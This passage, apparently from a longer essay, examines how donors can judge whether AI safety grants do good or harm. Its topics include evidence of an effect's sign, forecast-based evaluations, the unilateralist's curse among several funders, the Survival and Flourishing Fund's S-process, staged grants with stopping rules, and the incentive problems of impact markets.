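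Donors rarely check their results even where checking is possible. Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, points out that GiveWell began evaluating its past grants only in 2025. It found that some had done much better than its models predicted and others worse. Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, also cites a survey of 22 people who give away much of what they earn. Thirteen of them, including four of the six who worked at frontier AI companies, couldn't tell whether work on AI governance achieves anything.

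In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Trazzi asked whether anyone had published estimates of how much giving a particular group, say, $10 million would reduce extinction risk. One commenter answered that people could make such estimates but would have to invent many of the inputs, and that changing those inputs would radically change the results. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, said the field changes too fast for slow studies. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election.

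Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, suspected that incentives matter too. Large funders and advisers gain little by publishing their analyses, and it takes a thick skin to criticize people in such a small field. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested estimating each project's effect under each of several worldviews. A donor could then see whether the sign of a grant's effect depends on the worldview, though not which worldview is right.

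### Evidence of size and evidence of sign

An observation should change a donor's view of whether an organization does good or harm only if that observation is more likely in one case than in the other. A capable group might have a 90% chance of publishing ten influential papers whether it does good or harm. A donor who starts out 50% confident that the group does good should still be 50% confident after seeing the papers.

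Suppose that organizations that will do good keep a promise that requires a sacrifice 80% of the time, and harmful ones keep it 40% of the time. A kept promise raises the donor's estimate of the probability that the organization will do good from 50% to 67%, and a broken one lowers it to 25%. Two kept promises, if they are independent, raise it to 80%, which only just reaches the break-even probability for an organization whose possible harm is four times its possible benefit.

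| Evidence | What it mainly shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, citations, meetings, graduates | Size | Developers may cite a paper because it helps them build stronger models |
| Adoption by governments or companies | Size | A law or method may have unintended effects |
| Published plans, governance, promises kept or broken | Direction | Plans are cheap to write and leaders can change them |
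| Competing investors, staff's other job offers | Displacement | Nobody observes what these people would actually have done |

Even evidence of an effect's size is often weaker than it looks. Lewars describes a group that reported making 20 policy recommendations and admitted, when pressed, that only a fifth had been even partially implemented. Another group boasted that someone it had placed in government had written a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council, but the administration had done the exact opposite of what the memo recommended.

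The best evidence of whether an organization's effect is beneficial or harmful comes from actions that require it to give something up. A developer gives up speed or money when it keeps a safety commitment after a rival drops its own, but very little when it first publishes one. Outside assessments also help, especially when reviewers see internal evidence, as METR did at Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that sixteen major AI companies averaged 52% on a voluntary 2025 assessment of safety compliance. Such a score shows how careful a company is, but not whether the world would be safer without it.

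Displacement data show how much of an organization's effect a donor is responsible for, but they can't settle the sign of that effect either. If a funding round had five times as many buyers as it needed, one investor's money probably changed little. Evidence about where the staff would otherwise have worked is harder to find, but for a new developer it may matter more than evidence about funding.

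### Attempts at a GiveWell for AI safety

In 2025 one writer proposed that Manifund publish evaluations of AI safety groups, as GiveWell does in global health, and spent about 20 hours trying to start. There were more than 50 groups, too many to assess at once, so the writer narrowed the search to the 13 nonprofits whose work might help make superintelligent AI safe. Six of those were publicly asking for donations. The writer was "pretty unsure" how to rank the six and gave no figures for their cost-effectiveness. The writer mentioned the possibility of harm only in a footnote, as one of the obvious reasons such analysis is difficult.

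Later that year, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, chose something easier to count. They estimated how many minutes people spent watching each channel and multiplied this by three quality factors:

*viewer-minutes* × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the importance of the audience, *Qf* is how well the video conveys its message, and *Qm* is how closely that message fits the donor's values. Dividing by the cost gives quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and good channels produced about 150 to 300. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and advertising on YouTube about 8.

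The results depended on disputed data. One creator said that the study had greatly undercounted his viewers and overstated his costs, and that the correct figure for his short videos was 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18. In the forum version, *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Abramovitch accepted that the study probably had mistakes but defended his treatment of costs. He had counted unpaid work at the rate each creator asked for, because otherwise people could look cost-effective by not paying themselves. He also acknowledged that he had measured the average effect of each dollar, although a donor needs to know the effect of the next one.

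This study did allow for harm, because *Qm* runs from −1 to 1. A donor who strongly favours pausing AI might give a video about a pause +1, while one who thinks a pause would be disastrous might give it −1. If the video earns 200 minutes per dollar before multiplying by *Qm*, it is worth +200 to the first donor and −200 to the second, so the sign depends on the donor's judgment even though the size comes from the data.

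The method doesn't count harm caused by a message the donor likes. For example, a video about AI safety careers might inspire someone to join a capabilities team. Abramovitch noted that *Qa* could in theory be negative, because donors might prefer that some people never saw a video, but he suggested ignoring this. These viewers may be the most important ones to count for a donor who worries that the videos might do more harm than good.

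### Comparing forecasts with and without a grant

In 2026 FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate what a donation would change. It chose 18 AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July and used its tool to forecast each one's success with none, part or all of the requested funding. The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal.

Success meant that, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take some costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch defined the actor and the action separately for each proposal. These are some of the results:

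| Group and what counts as success | Full request | No donation | Full donation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: its campaign statements list 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
| AI Safety Camp: recognized safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 points |
| Transluce: two developers or government institutes document its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 points |
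| PauseAI US: ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 points |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supports | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 points |

The forecast for no donation allows for other donors stepping in, so the gain is an estimate of the donor's counterfactual effect. The Tarbell Center is the most likely of the five to succeed, but a donation would hardly affect its chances. The gains also have to be compared with the cost. AI Safety Camp gains 2 points per $10,000 and ControlAI only 0.3, although ControlAI's target of 250 parliamentarians may matter much more than the training camp's two outputs.

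FutureSearch did not forecast any harmful outcomes. It used adoption as a stand-in for impact and warned that its tool underemphasizes red flags that barely change the chance of success. A donor who expects a campaign to cause a backlash would count ControlAI's 31 points as a loss.

A donor could fix part of this by asking for a second forecast, this one of harm. Suppose the full donation to a campaign raises the chance of success by 31 percentage points and the chance of a damaging backlash by 10, and the backlash would be four times as bad as success would be good. (The backlash figures are invented.) If success is worth 1, the donation is worth 0.31 − (4 × 0.10) = −0.09. For a group that builds tools for developers, the second forecast might be the chance that a developer will credit those tools with making its models more capable.

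The forecasts will also be hard to check. Each proposal will get only one level of funding, so nobody will ever see the gain. After enough proposals, FutureSearch could check whether events it gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. If they did, that would be some reason to trust the forecasts that can't be checked.

### Ratings by people who know the field

Some evaluators rely mainly on judgement. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) surveyed nonprofits, drawing partly on his work recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He rated his confidence in most of them as high, medium or low instead of giving them scores, and he meant even a low rating as praise. He had too little time to investigate most of them thoroughly. He also disclosed several conflicts of interest and listed his own organization first.

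Mowshowitz discussed harm qualitatively. He worried, for instance, that training programmes might supply capabilities researchers to AI companies, and preferred programmes that were careful to avoid this. He left out groups that he considered a poor use of extra money, that his full opinion would hurt more than help, that he knew too little about, or that asked not to be listed. A reader therefore can't tell whether a missing group is harmful, ineffective, unfamiliar to Mowshowitz or just private, and donors don't see evidence that might have warned them.

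Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) score grant applications from −5 to +5, and the fund supports those whose average exceeds a threshold, which it had raised to 2.9. In principle, zero means the grant is no better than burning the money, and a negative score means it does harm. But one manager described usually giving a low positive score to a grant that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote the manager. This can change the result. Scores of 5, 4 and −1 average 2.67, so the grant is rejected, but if the doubtful manager gives +1 instead, the average is 3.33 and the grant is funded.

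The scores usually don't rest on explicit calculations. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that its managers made such calculations for 5–20% of grants.

Rethink Priorities (2023) included possible harm in a tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. One user described an example in which a project to reduce existential risk has a 97.3% chance of no effect. Any effect it does have is good 70% of the time, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The expected value is then 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6% of the value of success. The user found that the expected value became negative under nearly all the settings that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Anyone can see how the model counts harm and change the figures, but the figures are assumptions rather than measurements.

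In June 2025 the head of an advocacy group accused several major AI safety funders of having no formal criteria for most of their grants in AI governance. Those funders had turned his group down. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges awarded points for specific results. For example, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The AI funders' rejection letters contained no scores, and he couldn't tell what he should have done differently.

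One LTFF manager doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria and said LTFF deliberately employs people with different principles. Another grantmaker feared that groups would chase any formal criteria, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings. A third had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", with 100 micro-dooms equal to a cut of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe, but now thought that estimating correctly was so hard that funders mostly had to use their best judgement. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria, including whether applicants are aware of potential risks, but applies them "holistically".

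The critic replied that judges can add points for the quality of meetings and can overrule a score if they explain why. That answers the worry about targets well, but most of the measures he proposed, such as bills edited, meetings held and citations earned, show only the size of a group's effect. A homelessness programme can use such a list because housing people is good. A list for AI groups would also need negative points for plausible harms. The LTFF manager who was sceptical of formal criteria had raised a concern about direction, that the group might make its warnings about extinction vaguer to gain influence in Washington. The critic answered with published articles in which the group stated the danger plainly. A written criterion would have made it easier to decide who was right.

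### Small first grants and stopping rules

If no good test exists beforehand, a donor can learn from a small first grant. Suppose the donor gives the organization worth +10 or −10 a fifth of the money now and the rest a year later only if the evidence is good, and that the effect is proportional to the money. The first fifth has an expected value of 0. If the year's evidence is right about the sign 80% of the time, the remaining four fifths have an expected value of four fifths of 3, or +2.4. If the evidence shows only the size of the effect and not its sign, the whole plan has an expected value of 0.

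The first grant should therefore pay for something that could show whether the organization's effect is good or bad. A donor to a training programme could fund one class and see how many graduates join capabilities teams before paying for ten. A donor to a benchmark could require that no developer get private access to it, and see whether the organization accepts. Such restrictions are less effective when the organization has plenty of other money to spend on what the donor wanted to avoid.

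Writing down the conditions for ending funding before sending any money helps donors, because by the time of renewal they may know the staff and want the first grant to have been a good decision. Lewars advises donors to agree on a few indicators in writing, ask the organization for the probability of achieving each, and score them once a year, including the failures. A climate group he worked with gave itself a 65% chance of seeing Congress pass a bill on permits and a 25% chance of protecting a loan programme. Donors can use the probabilities to spot fundraisers who promise too much and groups that choose easy targets.

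Lewars thinks this should take a group about half a day. Someone with experience in such an organization replied that it usually takes longer, and much longer when several funders each want different indicators. Lewars agreed that funders should use the same ones.

His method mostly tracks success, but a donor could ask for probabilities of harm in the same way. A training programme might estimate a 10% chance that more than one in twenty graduates will work on capabilities within two years, and agree that the donor will stop funding it if that happens. The donor would still have to decide what counts as harm. Lewars concedes that if reasonable people disagree about whether slowing AI is good, no monitoring plan will settle the disagreement.

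Mowshowitz argues that people who must repeatedly justify themselves spend time raising money and choose work that looks good to funders over work they think is best. He prefers to give trusted individuals money with no conditions. As a compromise, a funder could promise several years of support, let the organization choose its own work, and withdraw only for harms on a short list. This would remove most of the pressure to produce impressive numbers, which are weak evidence of whether the organization's effect is good or bad.

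### When the organization no longer needs the funder

A stopping rule works only if withdrawing the donor's money would stop the work. If a donor supplies half an organization's budget, withdrawing halves the budget when nobody else would replace the donation, but cuts it by only 5% when others would replace nine tenths of it. In the example of the staged grant, if other funders would pay for the remaining four fifths regardless, the plan is worth 0 instead of +2.4, because the donor learns the sign of the organization's effect but can't stop the work.

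The displacement argument implies that when other investors are eager to pay, a concerned investor's money does little harm, but also that threatening to withdraw it has little effect. Open Philanthropy planned to ask OpenAI questions before renewing its three-year grant, but Microsoft invested $1 billion before the grant ended, so a threat not to renew would have had little force.

*We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates*, a 2026 proposal, would make the rule automatic. A third party would hold a laboratory's funding in escrow until the laboratory could prove how it was using its computers. Sensors and monitoring software would cut off the money within milliseconds of a violation. A commenter replied that donors have little leverage over frontier companies, because those companies pay for their safety work out of revenue and philanthropic money goes mostly to nonprofits,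 academics and small research teams. The commenter thought verifying how companies use computing power was very promising, but as a tool for governments.

Donors have the most power over organizations like Redwood Research, which had received a total of about $25 million from Open Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how a nonprofit that relies on a few large grants can lose almost all its revenue from one year to the next. A stopping rule could close such a group within months, but it would hardly affect a leading developer. If a donor funds ten new groups and one becomes a leading developer, the rule will still work on the nine that stayed small, but not on the one that could do the most harm.

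Donors who expect an organization to outgrow them should therefore ask for its most important commitments at the start, in a form that someone else can enforce. For example, a contract that lets an independent body publish its safety findings could remain useful after the grant runs out.

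## Several funders with different estimates of the same organization

A donor who turns down a harmful organization achieves little if another funder pays for it. When several funders assess the same organization, some will overestimate its value, and the organization may need funding from only one of them.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can start something that affects everyone. Even if they all want only the common good, harmful projects go ahead too often, because the person who acts tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. In the 1850s, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two in 1859. Their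 descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Economists know a similar problem from auctions. The winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

### From one funder to ten

Suppose a project's true value is −1. Each funder's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A funder backs the project if the estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. This happens 16% of the time. If *p* is that chance and *n* funders judge the project separately, the chance that at least one of them backs it is

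1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This probability is 58% for five funders and 82% for ten. It is this high even though no funder is biased or selfish and the average of their estimates is about right, because the highest estimate determines whether the organization gets funded.

This calculation assumes that the funders' errors are independent, but funders read the same reports and talk to the same experts. If half the variance of each error is common to all five funders, the chance that at least one backs the project falls from 58% to about 41%. If they all make exactly the same error, it is 16% again. Shared errors still offer little protection, because the same mistake can lead all five to give.

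The calculation also assumes that one funder is enough, which is realistic for a group that needs $100,000. A project worth −1 that needed money from all five funders would get it only 0.01% of the time. A frontier developer needs billions, which no single donor can supply, but it can approach hundreds of investors and needs only the most optimistic of them.

A careful funder acting alone can't do much about the curse. If one of the ten funders refuses to back anything, the chance that the project goes ahead falls only from 82% to 79%.

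### What funders can do about it

Five funders could agree on a different rule. The table gives the chance that a project goes ahead under each rule, for a harmful project worth −1 and a good one worth +1, with independent errors:

| Rule | Project worth −1 | Project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can fund it | 58% | 99.99% |
| One funder decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
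| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one of the five can veto it | 0.01% | 42% |

Averaging the estimates works best here, but the funders have to find each other and spend time comparing notes. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. Sharing can also be dangerous, for instance if the funders are assessing research that someone could misuse.

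A majority vote is almost as good and doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought." Deciding who votes is difficult. Limiting the vote to those able to carry out a project leaves out people who thought it was a bad idea and therefore never acquired the means to do it. A vote among the heads of AI companies on whether to build more powerful systems would have this bias, because people who considered such systems too dangerous mostly didn't start AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the project would affect, and excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

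Funders who can't communicate can each demand a higher estimate before they give. If a funder's decision matters only when all the others have said no, it should estimate what the project is probably worth given that they have. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when projects' true values are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0 for a lone funder, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four funders, raising it from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of funding a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance of funding one worth +1 falls only from almost 100% to 94%. But to set the right threshold, each funder needs to know roughly how many others are considering the project.

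Past refusals are also useful evidence. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. A funder with a favourable estimate should be 84% confident that the project is good. If one equally reliable funder has already judged it harmful, the two opinions cancel and the confidence falls to 50%. If four such funders have, it falls below 1%.

Many refusals are much weaker evidence of harm than this. A funder may have run out of money, or may never support that kind of work. If funders turn down 90% of harmful projects and 80% of good ones, four refusals only lower a donor's confidence that a project is good from 84% to 77%. A donor should therefore ask why the others declined. Applicants who have to list their earlier rejections may suffer if the next funder treats every one as a judgement of harm.

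### Good projects that caution would stop

Giving each of the five funders a veto reverses the curse, because any one of them can then block a good project by underestimating it. In the table, a project worth +1 is blocked 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this arrangement to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that all the others support.

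Rules like this hurt unusual projects most because people disagree more about those projects. If the standard deviation of each funder's error is 2 instead of 1, a project worth +1 avoids a veto by any of five funders only 16% of the time.

History gives some reason to worry about too much caution. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Presumably most of his colleagues with access to them thought leaking them was wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had deferred to the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might not have done more good than harm if people had always followed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in arguing against them.

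They reply that lone actors who succeeded may be better remembered than those who failed. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries deferred far too much to authority, so a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right balance. In those circumstances, the curse could have been real and still done good. The second point applies to AI funding only if funders are too timid. That may be true of funders who make small research grants, but it is hard to believe that investors in frontier developers are too timid.

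*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action that affects everyone, including fully rational agents. Funders who already allow for the curse don't need a further correction. For example, if five funders each raise their threshold to 1 and also require a majority, they fund a project worth +1 only 50% of the time, compared with 97% if they only require a majority.

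### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn on grants using the S-process, short for "simulation process", which is designed to let individual evaluators' enthusiasm decide. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, made with the help of 12 evaluators, known as recommenders. SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026.

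People who have taken part describe roughly these steps:

1. For each applicant, a recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. This gives the marginal value of each further dollar.
2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
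4. A program hands out the money $1,000 at a time. It gives each $1,000 to the recommender with the highest value on Tallinn's curves, and then to the applicant with the highest value on that recommender's curves. It updates the values and repeats.
5. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender gives a laboratory's first dollar a value of 10, falling steadily to 0 at $100,000, and values every other use of the money at 5. The program then gives the laboratory $50,000 from this recommender's share, because the next dollar would be worth less than 5. The laboratory still gets the $50,000 if another recommender values it at zero.

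In recent rounds the fund has added a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It accounted for $3.58 million of the 2025 total, about a tenth. FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, which suggests broad support. PIBBSS, which supports AI safety research, was recommended for $1,014,000. All but $12,000 of that came from a group of three recommenders, and none came from the simulated one. The other nine didn't necessarily dislike PIBBSS, because recommenders often leave funding an organization to whoever likes it most and spend their own share elsewhere.

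The S-process partly protects against the curse because recommenders hear each other's objections before they settle their curves. Competition for money also helps, since a recommender with better uses for the money won't fund a project that looks only slightly good. Scarcity therefore works like a higher threshold. In the model, the chance that at least one of six independent funders backs a project worth −1 is 65% with a threshold of 0 and 13% with a threshold of 1. But in an earlier round with six recommenders and $9.6 million, one recommender reported that there was almost too much money. Any recommender acting alone would have returned a substantial part of it, and most applicants only had to seem better than nothing. A large inflow of new donations could therefore make the curse worse even if every evaluator is as careful as before.

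### Whether a negative judgement counts

The same recommender complained that the process hardly distinguished between thinking a group was mediocre and thinking it was terrible. Either way, the recommender gave it nothing and someone else could fund it. He suggested letting people enter negative numbers that everyone could see. The fund's announcements for 2024 and 2025 don't mention any such change.

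Recommenders had other ways to object. At first, any of them could keep a grant off the public list, although the money would still go out. They unanimously gave up this power because leaving a grant on the list would have looked like approving of it. They could also issue an ultimatum, but only in an extreme case. Persuasion was more effective, and several groups that some recommenders wanted to fund and others considered harmful received nothing.

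Recommenders can now publicly disendorse a grant, which puts an asterisk beside it but doesn't cancel it. In 2025 at least two of them disendorsed a $667,000 grant to the company Ovelle Bio, and $108,000 of that still came from the simulated average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute despite more than one disendorsement. Donors who read these lists learn that someone objected, but not why.

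At the Long-Term Future Fund, a negative score counts against a grant because it lowers the average of the managers' scores, so one manager can block a project that five others like. If five managers give a project +4 and a sixth gives it 0, the average is 3.3, which is above the threshold of 2.9. If the sixth gives it the minimum of −5, the average is 2.5 and the fund rejects it.

Recommenders don't share a scale, which would make it harder to add negative scores to the S-process. Two recommenders with the same opinion of a project may give it a 10 and a 2. A recommender who dislikes a project could also exaggerate. If five recommenders give it +4 and there is no lower limit, a sixth can bring the average to zero by entering −20, whether or not the harm would be five times as large as the benefit. Funders could reduce this problem by limiting how negative a score can be and asking for a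 written reason. A strongly negative score could then trigger a discussion instead of deciding the result.

### Paying for results afterwards

Funders can also wait to see how a project turns out and reward it if it did good. They then don't have to predict its effect, but someone still has to pay for the work at the start. *Impact Markets*, an essay on designing such schemes, notes that simple prizes don't help useful projects get funded unless someone adds a way to invest. In an impact market, an investor pays for a project and receives a certificate, which a charitable funder may later buy for about as much as the project's good effects are worth.

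In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt explain that investors profit if a risky project turns out well but pay nothing towards the harm if it turns out badly.

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of doing $10 million of good, a 20% chance of doing $30 million of harm, and a 60% chance of no effect. Its expected value to the world is (0.2 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) − 1 = −$5 million. The investor's expected profit is (0.2 × 10) − 1 = +$1 million, because the certificate is worth $10 million after a success and nothing otherwise. The profit would be the same if the possible harm were $300 million.

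One critic argued that the market makes a difference only to projects that nobody would have funded without it, and that these are unusually likely to be harmful because ordinary donors have already had a chance to support them and haven't. Supporters answer that the market would also find excellent projects that donors overlook or can't evaluate. If each of these were worth $2 million, the market would do more good than harm only by funding more than five of them for every two gambles like the one above.

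The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already runs a limited version of this idea. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes how about 40 "speculators" recommend quick grants from budgets that the fund later refills according to how highly the S-process values their choices. In its example, a speculator with a $200,000 budget recommends a $50,000 grant. The evaluators judge the grant to be worth $33,000 of the best-spent money in the round, and Tallinn sets a multiplier of three, so the speculator gets back $99,000 and ends up with $249,000.

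The description includes no fines for harm. If the evaluators consider the grant worthless, the speculator's budget falls to $150,000, and the formula doesn't reduce it further if they consider the grant disastrous. Speculators are still less tempted to gamble than they would be in an open market, because they can't keep any of the money and their reputations suffer if a grant looks bad. The evaluators also usually judge a grant in the next round, when they still have to estimate most of its effects instead of rewarding a lucky result.

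### Making investors pay for possible harm

People building an impact market proposed a similar fix, in which the final buyer pays for what a project could reasonably have been expected to achieve when it began, and pays nothing for a reckless project that happened to succeed. In the example, the buyer would have to reject at least half of the successful gambles to remove the investor's profit.

One supporter expected buyers to manage this, since they know more than the original funders did and can guard against hindsight bias. The critic replied that judging whether a project was a good bet is often extremely hard, citing the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. A market that nobody controls may also attract less careful buyers, and investors would profit from recruiting them.

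The builders could screen projects before anyone sells certificates for them, but they would again have to predict which projects will do harm. They could instead require investors to leave a deposit that they lose if the project does harm. A deposit of $5 million would cancel the expected profit in the example, and $30 million would cover the damage. Few investors would put up so much for a $1 million project, and no deposit could compensate for human extinction.

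Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also apply their argument to impact markets themselves. Setting one up could do a lot of harm, so they think funders should pay for this work only in advance. If the builders expected a reward for success, they would have the same reason as the market's investors to ignore the risks.

One commenter compared this to limited liability, which lets shareholders keep a company's profits without paying its debts if it fails. Societies accept that arrangement because it encourages people to invest in new ventures. It also means someone who buys $1 million of shares in an AI developer can lose at most $1 million, however much harm the company does.
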